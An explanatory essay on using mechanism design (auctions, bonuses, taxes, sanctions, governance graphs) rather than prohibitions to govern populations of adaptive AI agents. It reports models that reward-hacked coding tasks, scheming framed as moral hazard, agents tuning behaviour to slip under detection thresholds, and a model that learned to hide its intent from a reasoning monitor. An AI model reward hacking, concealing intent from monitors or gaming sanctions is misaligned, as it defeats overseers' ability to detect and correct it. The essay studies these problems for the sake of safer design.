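# Changing incentives instead of listing prohibitions: mechanism design for populations of adaptive AI agents

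## Prohibitions, payoffs and why agents find the next loophole

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules that would produce it. The designer may be a government selling radio licences, a firm dividing work among contractors, or a group of farmers splitting the cost of a drainage ditch. Participants know things the designer does not, such as how much the ditch is worth to each of them, and they act in their own interest. If a farmer's share of the bill rises with the benefit he reports, he will understate the benefit. The designer therefore looks for rules under which participants gain most by reporting truthfully. Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations of the theory in 1960 and 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to the Nobel prize he shared, describes how the theory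 was later applied to auctions, regulation and taxation.

Economists now apply the same tools to AI agents, programs that write and run code, manage inboxes or place trades on someone's behalf. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from the fact that these systems get their behaviour and abilities from training, not from a specification, so whoever deploys them knows neither what they aim at nor everything they can do. When such an agent does something unwanted, the obvious remedy is a prohibition, a rule that bans a named behaviour. Often the agent then switches to something very similar, the designer bans that too, and the sequence repeats. Mechanism design is attractive because it might end this patch cycle by changing what is rewarded.

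### The option next to the forbidden one

An optimising agent scores the options it knows of and takes the highest. Suppose it has four, scoring 100, 98, 97 and 40, where the first three are versions of one trick and the fourth is doing the job honestly. The designer notices the trick and attaches a penalty of 100, but the wording covers only the first version. That version drops to 0 and the agent moves to the one that scores 98. It needs no defiance or special interest in the forbidden behaviour to do this. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour was probably a high-value one by the agent's own measure. Its close variants tend to share whatever made it score well, and the penalty affects only those that fit its wording. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most similar to the forbidden one among those the prohibition fails to cover.

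Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes a hypothetical AI whose programmers give it the goal of human happiness. At first it tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers make it more capable, so it can consider a wider range of plans, and the one it ranks highest is giving people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and subtract 100 points from any event in which the AI administers heroin. After the next gain in capability, the best plan is cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI starts researching a happiness drug that isn't on it. They penalise the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, so it plans to have an external machine administer the drugs. When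 they extend the penalty to machines, it prepares to pay humans to do it. They then penalise involuntary drugging by anybody, while trying not to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After they penalise persuasion too, the AI goes back to helping landladies.

The AI later becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and then it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates. Every ban in the story prevented what it named, but the next failure came when the AI gained new options, even though all the old bans were still in force. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour after the next gain in capability.

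Arbital lists three conditions for this. First, the agent must be searching for whatever scores well, so that it keeps searching after one option is blocked. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list every option close to the forbidden one. A ban on the centre square in tic-tac-toe is complete because a person can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every possible chemical for a substitute before banning heroin. Third, the designer must be unable to define a good result outright. Chess is rich, but a win can be defined exactly, so nobody has to correct a chess program's goal one move at a time. If any of these conditions fails, a plain ban may be enough.

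A commenter on the article doubted that the difficulty would come up much, because maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty looked too hopeless for reasonable developers to build. The reply was that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich space, however their makers describe them. Later training practice gives this reply some support. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training language-model agents by rewarding successful attempts, describes models that earned rewards on coding tasks by finding the finished answer in version histories, build folders and package caches. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering. The models were optimising an imperfect measure of good programming, and the developers made repairs after discovering the problems.

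### When many agents copy what works

In the happiness story, one AI does all the searching. When a thousand agents try a thousand variations, only one has to stumble on the loophole. The others can copy it without any ingenuity of their own if they can see what worked.

*Maco-RL* shows how strong this effect can be. In one early run, the shortcut appeared in 12.33 per cent of all attempts on one family of coding tasks, and in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. If a new generation of agents copied rewarded attempts at random, the shortcut's share would rise from the first figure to the second in a single round. These were attempts within a training run, not separate agents, but training by reward has a similar effect because it makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

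Enforcement also affects which behaviours survive. Bergemann and colleagues separate two ways in which an AI system might come to misbehave only when oversight is weak. It may understand its situation, recognise a test, and work out how its answers will affect its later treatment. Or repeated selection may produce the same pattern without any system understanding or planning it, because developers retrain or remove the systems whose misconduct they detect, while undetected misconduct persists. In the second case, a designer with incomplete detection ends up selecting for misconduct that the detector misses.

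When there are many agents, the best choice for each also depends on what the others do. If half the sellers in a market adopt a trick that cuts their costs, the others lose customers, and a seller who would rather not use the trick may have to adopt it to stay in business. Game theory is the study of such situations, and a single auction is enough to introduce its vocabulary.

### One item, two payment rules

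A seller offers one item and takes sealed bids. One bidder values it at 10 and expects its only rival to bid 6. The bidder is an *agent*, anyone or anything that chooses among actions. Its *payoff* is what the result is worth to it, which is its value minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses. Its *type* is what it knows about itself that the seller does not, in this case that it values the item at 10. An AI agent's type also includes its preferences, its capabilities and its information about the world. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns bids into a winner and a price.

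Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, its only rival bids 6, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding 10 wins but gains nothing, while bidding 6.01 wins and gains 3.99. The bidder's *best response*, the action that serves it best given what the other does, is to bid just above 6, which economists call shading. A seller who wants bids to reflect true values might require each bidder to declare what the item is worth to it and bid that amount. The bidder can then use the nearest unblocked strategy, which is to declare 6.01 and bid 6.01. The seller can check that the two numbers match, but not whether either matches the true value of 10.

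Real bidders rarely know the rival's bid. Say each of two bidders knows only that the other's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. If the rival always bids half its value, the bidder with a value of 10 should bid 5. It then wins half the time and gains 5 when it does, an average of 2.5, whereas a bid of 4 or of 6 brings the average down to 2.4. The same holds for the rival. Each strategy is a best response to the other, and that is an *equilibrium*. William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, derived the general formula for N bidders in this position, where v is the bidder's value and b its bid:

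$$b = \frac{N-1}{N}\,v$$

More competition shrinks the shading but never ends it.

Vickrey, writing in 1961, proposed a different payment rule. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The payoffs of the bidder who values the item at 10 then look like this:

| Own bid | Rival bids 6 | Rival bids 8 | Rival bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

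Bidding 7 never makes the item cheaper, because the rival's bid sets the price. If the rival bids 8, the bidder just misses a purchase that would have gained 2. Bidding 13 changes the result only when the rival bids between 10 and 13, and then the bidder pays, say, 12 for something worth 10. Lecture notes such as Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* give the general argument in a few lines. Let v be the item's value to the bidder and p the highest rival bid. Winning is worth v − p whatever the winner bid, so the bidder should win when p is below v and lose when p is above it. Bidding exactly v ensures this. The bidder doesn't need to predict the rival's bid, which Vickrey counted as a benefit in itself because bidders no longer have to put effort into studying one another.

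A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each agent's best response when the others are honest. It is *strategy-proof* if honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others do. (Hurwicz used "incentive compatible" for the stronger property, so older texts can be confusing.) The second-price auction is both. The earlier auction, in which the winner pays its own bid and values lie between 0 and 20, becomes incentive compatible but not strategy-proof if the seller promises to enter half of each declared value as that bidder's bid. Against an honest rival, honest declaration is now best, because the seller already lowers the bid on the bidder's behalf. But against a rival certain to declare 12, and so to bid 6, a bidder with a value of 10 should declare slightly more than 12. The same idea of building agents' strategic behaviour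 into the rules underlies the revelation principle, the theorem that any outcome some mechanism can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by one in which agents report their types honestly.

Small changes to a payoff rule can undo the result. Vickrey noted that if the winner paid the third-highest bid, bidders would bid above their true values and would again have to guess about their rivals.

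### Stated rules, enforced rules and payoffs

If the seller only prints "Bid your true value" on the bidding form, the rule is stated but not enforced. It changes no payoffs and works only on bidders who care about following rules for their own sake. If the seller also rejects bids that break the rule or fines the bidders, the rule is enforced. Enforcement changes payoffs, but only for acts that the wording covers and the enforcer detects, and the seller cannot tell whether a bid is untruthful without knowing the bidder's true value. Under the second-price rule, no bid is an offence. The seller applies the same pricing to every bid, however unusual, and does not need to inspect bids or know that the bidder's true value is 10.

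An enforced ban can be written as an extreme payoff rule. Bergemann and colleagues do this by giving a prohibited action a reward of minus infinity. A permission set, which lists what an agent may do, can be written the same way, with minus infinity on everything else. Arbital leans towards this approach when it recommends approved strategies over an ever-growing blacklist. In practice, prohibitions, permission sets and redesigned payoffs differ in how they treat an action nobody foresaw. A list of prohibitions leaves its payoff intact. A permission set blocks it, along with any harmless new action. A redesigned payoff makes it unprofitable, but only if the payoff rule covers it.

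*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained language models for reward inside simulated systems of regulation, banned each loophole the models exploited, and found that new ones kept appearing. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole more than they reduced what the models eventually found. The paper's explanation is that many patches covered the visible behaviour but left the reward for it intact. The institutions were simulated and a language model did the scoring, so the result is evidence about how the cycle of patching and exploitation works, but it doesn't measure how real regulators fare.

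The proviso about reach matters even in the auction. Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude. If the bidder with a value of 10 pays its rival to bid nothing, the price falls from 6 to 0, and neither bid looks wrong. The seller can also cheat by adding a fake bid of 9.99, so Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and hand them over together. The seller must also keep its promise to charge 6 after seeing the bid of 10, which economists call commitment. So even a mechanism that lists no offences depends on some outside prohibitions, which somebody has to enforce.

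Can the designer of a population of adaptive AI agents stop having to patch one loophole after another by choosing payoffs that make the wanted behaviour each agent's best response? Or will the agents exploit whatever the new payoffs leave out, as they did with the old prohibitions?

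## The case for redesigning payoffs

Several groups of researchers argued in 2025 and 2026 that designers can get out of the patch cycle if they stop adding bans and work on payoffs. Each group has its own vocabulary, but they share a line of reasoning:

1. A list of prohibitions is finite, while a capable agent has more strategies open to it than anyone could list.
2. An optimising agent searches for whatever scores best among the strategies the list omits.
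3. If the wanted behaviour is already the agent's best response, no omitted strategy scores higher, so there is nothing to search for.
4. A designer should therefore change the payoffs until the wanted behaviour is each agent's best response.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that agents have nothing left to search for once honesty is their best response. This is true by definition, because a best response does at least as well as every alternative, including those the designer never thought of. A designer who shows that honesty beats ten ways of cheating hasn't ruled out an eleventh that may give a higher payoff. The argument therefore needs payoff rules whose effect a designer can establish without checking each alternative.

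Economists wanted to redesign incentives long before anyone built AI agents. *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011) treats the structure of the economic system as an unknown to solve for, whereas economists had traditionally taken it as given. In Hurwicz's framework, an economist assumes what the participants want and believe, works out the equilibria under each set of rules, and can then compare a market with a tax or a vote.

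Such comparisons sometimes show that no rule delivers everything the designer wants. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a summary for general readers, describes Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who may want to buy it. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by offering less than it is worth to him. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can secure every trade that would benefit both sides in this situation if both are free to walk away. So even a designer who is right to change payoffs rather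 than list prohibitions may find that no set of payoffs fully achieves the goal.

### Paying for results when nobody can watch the work

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) starts from the economics of delegation. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent that has information the principal lacks and may have different goals. In an AI system, the principal can be a person or a supervising model that splits a job among specialised sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent has information that the supervisor lacks. Its reasoning may be hidden, and nobody can infer its intentions from its internal parameters. A supervisor that checked every step would have little reason to delegate.

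Economists distinguish *moral hazard*, in which an agent hides what it does, from *adverse selection*, in which it hides what it is. An employee who slacks off when the boss is out is an example of the first, and a used-car seller who hides a faulty gearbox is an example of the second. Rauba and colleagues apply the distinction to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its principal does not share. Moral hazard covers a model that sabotages a task and conceals it, while adverse selection covers one that behaves well until it has gained trust and deployment, and then exploits them. They expect scheming in equilibrium when aims conflict, observation is costly and nobody has put a mechanism in place.

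Their mechanism has two parts. A decision rule determines which outcomes can happen, and a transfer rule attaches rewards or penalties to them. Agent i's payoff is then

$$v_i = u_i(x,\theta_i) + m_i$$

where x is the outcome, θ_i is the agent's type, u_i is what the outcome is worth to an agent of that type, and m_i is the transfer. The designer cannot alter the type, but it can choose the transfer.

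Their worked example involves the owner of a goldmine and a miner. A good find is worth 2,000 to the owner and a poor one 500. The chance of a good find is two thirds if the miner works hard and one third if he shirks. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage, the miner finds hard work a burden and earns nothing extra for it, so he shirks. The owner expects this, pays the lowest possible wage, which is zero, and makes 1,000 on average. If the owner instead pays a bonus of 100 for a good find and nothing otherwise, the miner can expect about 67 for working hard and 33 for shirking. In the example, that difference is enough to make hard work worthwhile for him. The owner's expected profit rises to about 1,433, and the owner doesn't have to define shirking or detect it.

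One objection is that real people often fail to maximise anything, so models of rational agents may fit AI systems badly too. Rauba and colleagues reply that assuming rationality is more natural for AI systems than for people, because developers train these systems to optimise objective functions. Training may well produce an agent that pursues something consistently, but the bonus works only if the agent values it. Miners want money, but it is much less clear what reward a language model would value. The paper also leaves open what a contract with such a model would be, suggesting only that deployment to the public might count as signing. It calls for research and does not test a mechanism on AI agents.

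### Taxes and deposits in a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that most safety work assumes artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single model. It might instead emerge from a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. To produce a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a fourth coordinates the work, though none of them could have written the report alone. Such a network may have no single mind to align, but a designer can still shape the agents' incentives by setting the terms on which they transact.

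The Google DeepMind team would therefore confine agents to a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that Tomašev also led, introduced the term "sandbox economy" for such markets and classified them by whether someone planned them and how freely they connect to the outside world. Inside the market, agents would pay a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge for the harm they do to others.

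Suppose many agents share a database and one of them fills it with near-copies of existing entries. Every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate, while the agent responsible loses nothing. Under the proposal, software compares each new entry with the existing ones and charges the agent a high fee if the text is, say, 95 per cent redundant, or a low fee if it adds new, verifiable information. The fee discourages spam without a rule against it, but setting it requires a good measure of redundancy. Tomašev and colleagues concede that duplicates are sometimes useful, so each application would need its own way of estimating what information is worth.

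Payoffs can also discourage safety. An agent that runs careful checks spends more on computing and answers more slowly, so it may lose business to a careless rival. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let careful agents charge higher prices. They also propose that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently.

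All of this is only one of four layers of defence, alongside safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The team expects no single measure to be enough and says that many of its proposals still need to be developed in practice. It therefore supports redesigning payoffs as a starting point, but doesn't claim that this alone would end the patch cycle.

### One institution for any number of agents

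In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on the DeepMind team's call. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour in agents that pursue their own goals and can deceive their evaluators, so they ask instead which environments make compliance the best response. Agents could then keep their goals, including a preference for deception, as long as acting on those goals brought no net benefit.

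Their formal argument is short. Let u_i(a) be agent i's payoff when the agents together take the actions a. An institution subtracts a sanction S_i(a) from it whenever agent i departs from the prescribed behaviour:

$$u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a)$$

Suppose everyone is complying and one agent could gain 100 by breaking the rules. If it is sure to face a sanction of 150, breaking them would leave it 50 worse off. When the sanction is certain and exceeds the largest gain any agent could make this way, no agent benefits from breaking the rules while the others comply, so compliance is an equilibrium.

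The inequality doesn't establish that compliance is each agent's dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the others do), although Pierucci and colleagues describe it that way. If misconduct gains an agent 100 when the others comply but 300 when they misbehave too, a sanction of 150 deters misconduct only while the others comply. Once misconduct has spread, each agent still nets 150 by joining in. The sanction would have to exceed 300 to make compliance dominant. This matters for adaptive agents that copy what works, because they may have started copying misconduct before the designer intervenes.

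The paper proposes applying sanctions through a *governance graph*, a public map of the statuses an agent can have and the events that change its status. An agent could go from active to warned, then to fined and to suspended, and it can return to good standing. A published rulebook, the manifest, defines violations. A program called the Oracle checks records of the agents' actions and messages to one another for violations, and another program, the Controller, imposes the consequences. The design borrows from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's work on human institutions, in which a norm becomes a rule when it gains an "or else", meaning a sanction for breaking it. An instruction in a model's prompt not to collude is a norm in this sense because it has no sanction attached.

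Pierucci and colleagues prefer institutions mainly because they take less work to check than the agents themselves, an argument they call the Complexity Reduction Thesis. To certify a population by inspecting its members, an overseer has to examine each agent and then each pair, since two agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand agents form 499,500. The overseer has to check a governance graph only once, however many agents it governs. After that, the work of tracking each agent's standing grows in proportion to N.

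Redesigning payoffs does save work, but less than the count implies. The checklist for the graph requires sanctions to exceed the gains from misconduct, and those gains depend on what the agents can do and what they want. A new agent with a more profitable form of misconduct can make a graph fail a check it passed the week before. The designer still has an easier job than an overseer who must understand every agent, because the designer only needs to know an upper limit on the gains.

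### How large a sanction has to be

A sanction deters less when the agent may escape it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, an experimental companion paper with the same main title, allow for this in their study of tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate against their customers without any explicit agreement. Their condition for deterrence is

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

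Here Δπ is the extra profit a firm makes per round by colluding instead of competing. The probability that evidence of the collusion triggers enforcement during the monitored period is p, and S is the firm's expected loss from fines and suspension if that happens.

If collusion earns a firm 100 a round and the chance of detection is 0.2, the sanction must be at least 500 (100 divided by 0.2). The firm breaks even at exactly 500, so a cautious designer would set the sanction a little higher. With a sanction of 400, the expected loss is only 80 a round, and collusion still earns the firm 20. If the chance of detection falls to 0.1, the required sanction doubles to 1,000.

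A designer can make up for poor detection with harsher sanctions only while the agent has enough to lose. If the agent can forfeit only a deposit of 300, deterring a violation that gains it 100 requires a detection chance of at least one in three. Slow detection also raises the sanction needed. If the agent gains 100 per round and evidence takes five rounds to build up, it has made 500 by the time it faces a 0.2 chance of punishment, so the sanction has to be at least 2,500.

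The condition does not depend on the agents' characters. Firms that care only about profit, and would otherwise collude, will compete once collusion costs them more than it brings in. In simulated markets run by language models, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found severe collusion in half of the ungoverned runs and in 5.6 per cent of those with enforced sanctions.

### Misconduct still needs a definition

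Misconduct has to be defined before anyone can estimate the chance of detecting it. In the governance graph, the manifest defines it, and Pierucci and colleagues say that the manifest lists forbidden actions. If an agent finds a variant of its trick that the Oracle doesn't recognise, the chance of detecting that variant is zero, so the expected fine stays at zero even if the designer raises the fine from 500 to a million. The designer's next step is to amend the manifest.

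This is the weaker form of the case for redesigning payoffs. It shows how large a penalty must be, but the penalty still enforces a prohibition and can end up in the patch cycle. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who support this approach, warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds and recommend testing institutions for loopholes and revising the manifest.

In the meantime, Pierucci and colleagues want the rules to be public so that outsiders can audit them and agents can predict the consequences of their actions. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind would instead keep some triggers secret, because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by slowing their transactions enough to avoid an automatic halt. Secret thresholds are harder to evade, but they deter agents less because the penalties are harder to foresee.

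The stronger form, such as the second-price auction, needs no definition of misconduct. The proof that honest bidding is best in that auction covers every possible bid, including bids that nobody has thought of. The goldmine bonus is partly similar, since the owner pays for gold and can ignore how the miner spends his day. The database fee falls in between. It sets no threshold that an agent could stay just under, but an agent that rewords old text until the software classifies it as new will pay less than it should.

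Only the stronger form fully supports the claim that an agent has nothing left to search for, and the AI proposals mostly offer the weaker form. Both Tomašev and colleagues and Pierucci and colleagues worry most about collusion, and they rely on detecting it and penalising the agents involved.

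## The case that a mechanism is one more specification to be gamed

Prohibitions fail because designers leave out some of what they mean, and a payoff rule can have the same flaw. A sceptic can therefore grant that payoffs work better than bans and still expect the patch cycle to continue. Instead of looking for behaviour the bans missed, agents would look for behaviour the payoff rule rewards too much or penalises too little, and the designer would have to keep amending the rule.

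### Actions and payoffs outside the model

A proof that honesty is a best response covers only the actions in the model, and a real agent may have others. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the agent picks its action from "a known finite universe". Their designer knows the full list of actions but not which of them a particular agent can carry out. One "action" can be a whole course of conduct over time, so in principle the list could include bribing a rival or breaking into the auctioneer's computer. In practice the designer would have to think of these things before pricing them, just as the author of a list of bans would have to think of them before banning them. A permission set avoids the need for such foresight, but a real designer then has to build something that stops every other action. Bergemann and colleagues don't draw this sceptical conclusion, so the argument is a reconstruction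 from their assumptions.

People also find actions that the modeller hasn't thought of. In a simple model of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teacher chooses how to divide her time between tested skills and everything else. But *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The paper's mathematics can include this kind of manipulation, but only after the modeller has thought of it.

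The payoffs in a model can be incomplete as well. In the second-price auction, suppose a bidder who values the item at 10 knows that its rival will bid 12. It can't gain by winning, so it loses nothing by honestly bidding 10. But suppose the two will meet again in another auction, and each unit the rival spends now is worth 0.5 to the bidder later. If the bidder bids 11.90, it still loses the auction, but the rival pays 1.90 more and the bidder gains 0.95. The proof that honest bidding is best is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that a losing bidder doesn't care what the winner pays.

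Defenders can reply that one general change replaces many patches, even if it can't replace them all. The second-price rule removes the reason to shade a bid by any amount, and leaves the seller with far fewer problems to guard against, such as side payments and fake bids. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues make a similar claim for their governance graph. They also recommend the smallest graph that will do the job, because each extra status, transition or parameter, including any added as a patch, gives agents more to exploit.

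This reply works best when agents have few ways to act outside the mechanism, as when a program can only submit a number to a sealed-bid auction. If an agent can also write code, send messages and open accounts, a proof about bids covers only a small part of what it can do.

### Rewards respond only to what someone measures

An agent can also stay within the model and do the wrong thing because the designer rewards the wrong thing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces this to a problem that economists and lawyers have long studied in contracts between people. A complete contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal by setting its reward for every action in every circumstance. In practice people can rarely write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but has no clause for a hurricane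 that destroys the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten. The parties can't think of everything, drafting costs money, and a clause is useless if it depends on facts that no one can prove to a court.

Much the same is true of a reward function, the rule that sets how much each action is worth to a system in training. Designers overlook circumstances, limit the engineering effort they put in, and want some things that no known training method can reward. OpenAI once trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and it scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, a redesigned payoff will also be misspecified, though perhaps less badly.

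Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once the goal a designer writes for an AI system differs from the intended one, the system behaves much like a self-interested employee. It pursues the written goal even when this harms something the designer cares about. The designer then loses the advantage he might otherwise have over an employer, whose employees arrive with their own goals.

Gaps in an incentive scheme are a bigger problem with AI systems than with people. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because if she broke it she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with only the per-box reward knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that human contracts work because law and custom fill the gaps, and they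 conjecture that AI alignment will need similar outside support. A payment scheme that succeeds in human markets may therefore not work for AI systems, since courts, reputations and consciences may have supplied part of the incentive.

### Paying for gold and losing the mine

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of the job. The goldmine owner's bonus worked because gold was all he wanted. Suppose he also needs the miner to prop up the tunnels, but can only weigh the gold and can't check the props. This miner doesn't mind working ten hours a day and doesn't care how he divides them. On a fixed wage, he digs for eight hours and props for two, as the owner asks, and the mine is worth 2,000.

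Now the owner adds a bonus of 1 for each hour's worth of gold. The miner earns 1 more for every hour he moves from propping to digging, with no extra effort, so he moves both hours. The tunnels collapse and the mine is worth nothing. A bonus of 100 has the same effect, except that he may dig for longer.

This is the multi-task problem. In a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent spends t₁ hours on the unmeasured task and t₂ on the measured one. It receives a fixed wage β and a bonus α per measured hour, and its effort costs C depend only on total hours. Its payoff is

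$$\alpha t_2 + \beta - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

Moving an hour from t₁ to t₂ leaves C unchanged and adds α, so the agent sets t₁ to zero for any positive α. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctual completion while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a builder can't easily sacrifice it to finish sooner. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would nullify a deadline.

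The problem is less severe if the two tasks help each other. If propping a tunnel also made digging easier, a bonus for gold would encourage both. But when the tasks compete for the agent's time and nobody can measure one of them, the designer has to weaken the reward for the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. It is easy to reward the car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for being considerate to other drivers, so the designer may need to reward speed less than they could.

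Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, so both tasks get done under a fixed wage. An AI system that responded only to reward would have no reason to do either task for a fixed wage.

### What better measurement buys

Bergemann and colleagues set out in a table what a designer can achieve with different measurements. The *action* is what the agent does, such as the treatment it chooses for a patient. The *state* is the fact that determines whether the action was right, such as the patient's disease. In simplified form:

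| | No measure of the state | Rough measure of the state | Exact measure of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure of the action** | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards reveal the agent's beliefs only as far as the rough measure can tell them apart | Rewards reveal the agent's beliefs about the state, but not what it wants or can do |
| **Rough measure of the action** | Rewards distinguish only the actions that the measure distinguishes | Rewards depend on two rough measures | Rewards for broad classes of action vary with the state |
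| **Exact measure of the action** | Each action has its own reward, the same in every state | Each action has its own reward, which varies with a rough measure of the state | Every combination has its own reward, and the designer gets the best possible result |

The table already allows rewards and penalties of any size, so a designer can't make up for a bad measurement by increasing them. A hospital that sees every prescription but never learns the diagnosis has to pay the same for an antibiotic whether the patient has pneumonia or a broken leg. Only exact measurement of both the prescription and the diagnosis guarantees the best result, and even that guarantee assumes that every action comes from the known list.

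Measurement matters less if the agent bears the consequences. If the owner sells the mine to the miner, a collapse becomes the miner's loss, so he props the tunnels without being asked. Holmstrom and Milgrom see this pattern in fast food. Franchisees pay at most 10 per cent of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives on sales or profit.

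Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that selling the firm to an AI agent would amount to giving it the true human objective, which nobody knows how to write down. They suggest a partial version, in which a system that tags photographs on a social network could also earn or lose reward according to the network's size, advertising revenue and bad publicity. This would penalize offensive mistakes that drive users away, but not harm that doesn't affect the company's results. Ownership doesn't help at all when the owner profits from the harm, as in a cartel, where firms collude because they keep their own profits.

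### A fine with a detector attached

The sanctions that researchers propose for AI markets need a detector as well as a payoff rule. Under the deterrence condition, a sanction of 500 with a detection chance of 0.2 just cancels a gain of 100 a round. Suppose the firms find a variant of their scheme that earns 90 a round with a detection chance of 0.05. The expected sanction falls to 25, so the variant still nets 65. Deterring it requires a sanction of 1,800 (90 divided by 0.05). If the designer sets the sanction that high, the firms can still profit from a milder variant that earns 60 a round with a detection chance of 0.01.

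| Strategy | Gain per round | Chance of detection | Net gain, sanction 500 | Net gain, sanction 1,800 | Net gain, sanction 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collusion | 100 | 0.20 | 0 | −260 | −1,100 |
| First variant | 90 | 0.05 | 65 | 0 | −210 |
| Second variant | 60 | 0.01 | 55 | 42 | 0 |

The firms treat the fine as one more penalty term and choose whatever scores best after subtracting it, like the happiness-maximising AI that moved from heroin to cocaine. Heavier fines shrink the gain from each scheme, but they also make a low chance of detection more valuable, so they push firms towards schemes that are hard to detect. No source states the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction that applies the deterrence condition of Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues to variants they don't discuss.

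Their own rulebook shows how firms could game a fixed threshold. One concentration measure sums the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 when two firms split a market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. The threshold for recovering good standing is 0.65. An 80 to 20 split gives 0.68, and a 77 to 23 split gives just under 0.65. Two firms that had divided the products between them, each with 80% of the market for its own product, could therefore meet the threshold by each giving up three points of that share. Other signals, such as how far each firm specialises in one product, might still reveal the arrangement.

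Raising the sanction also hurts innocent firms. A firm with a 0.02 chance of a false alarm each round expects to lose 10 a round under a sanction of 500 and 36 under one of 1,800. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tuned their detector to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some early collusion. A more sensitive detector would be more likely to catch a variant, but would also punish more honest firms. Training a model against a detector can also teach it to hide its intent. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to do this while it continued to exploit the task.

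Some mechanisms, such as second-price auctions and payments for forecasts, avoid these problems because they need no detector. Suppose a designer asks an agent for the probability q that a server will fail tonight, and pays 1 − (1 − q)² if it fails and 1 − q² if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 can expect 0.79 if it reports 0.7, but 0.75 if it reports 0.9. The designer doesn't have to define or detect dishonest forecasts. This works when the outcome is soon known and the agent can't influence it. An agent with access to the server could forecast failure with certainty, crash the server and collect the full payment of 1.

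Where a detector is unavoidable, defenders can still argue that a public rulebook helps. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues log every sanction and change of status with the evidence for it, and they give each version of the rules a digital fingerprint. If collusion rises after an amendment, an auditor can compare the two versions to see what changed, which is far easier than finding the cause inside a model's parameters. The log helps less with a variant that the detector has never flagged, because it contains no case to examine. Somebody has to become suspicious first, perhaps because of high prices, and can then run a new detector on the stored market data. A public rulebook can shorten each round of patching, but new variants will still require new patches.

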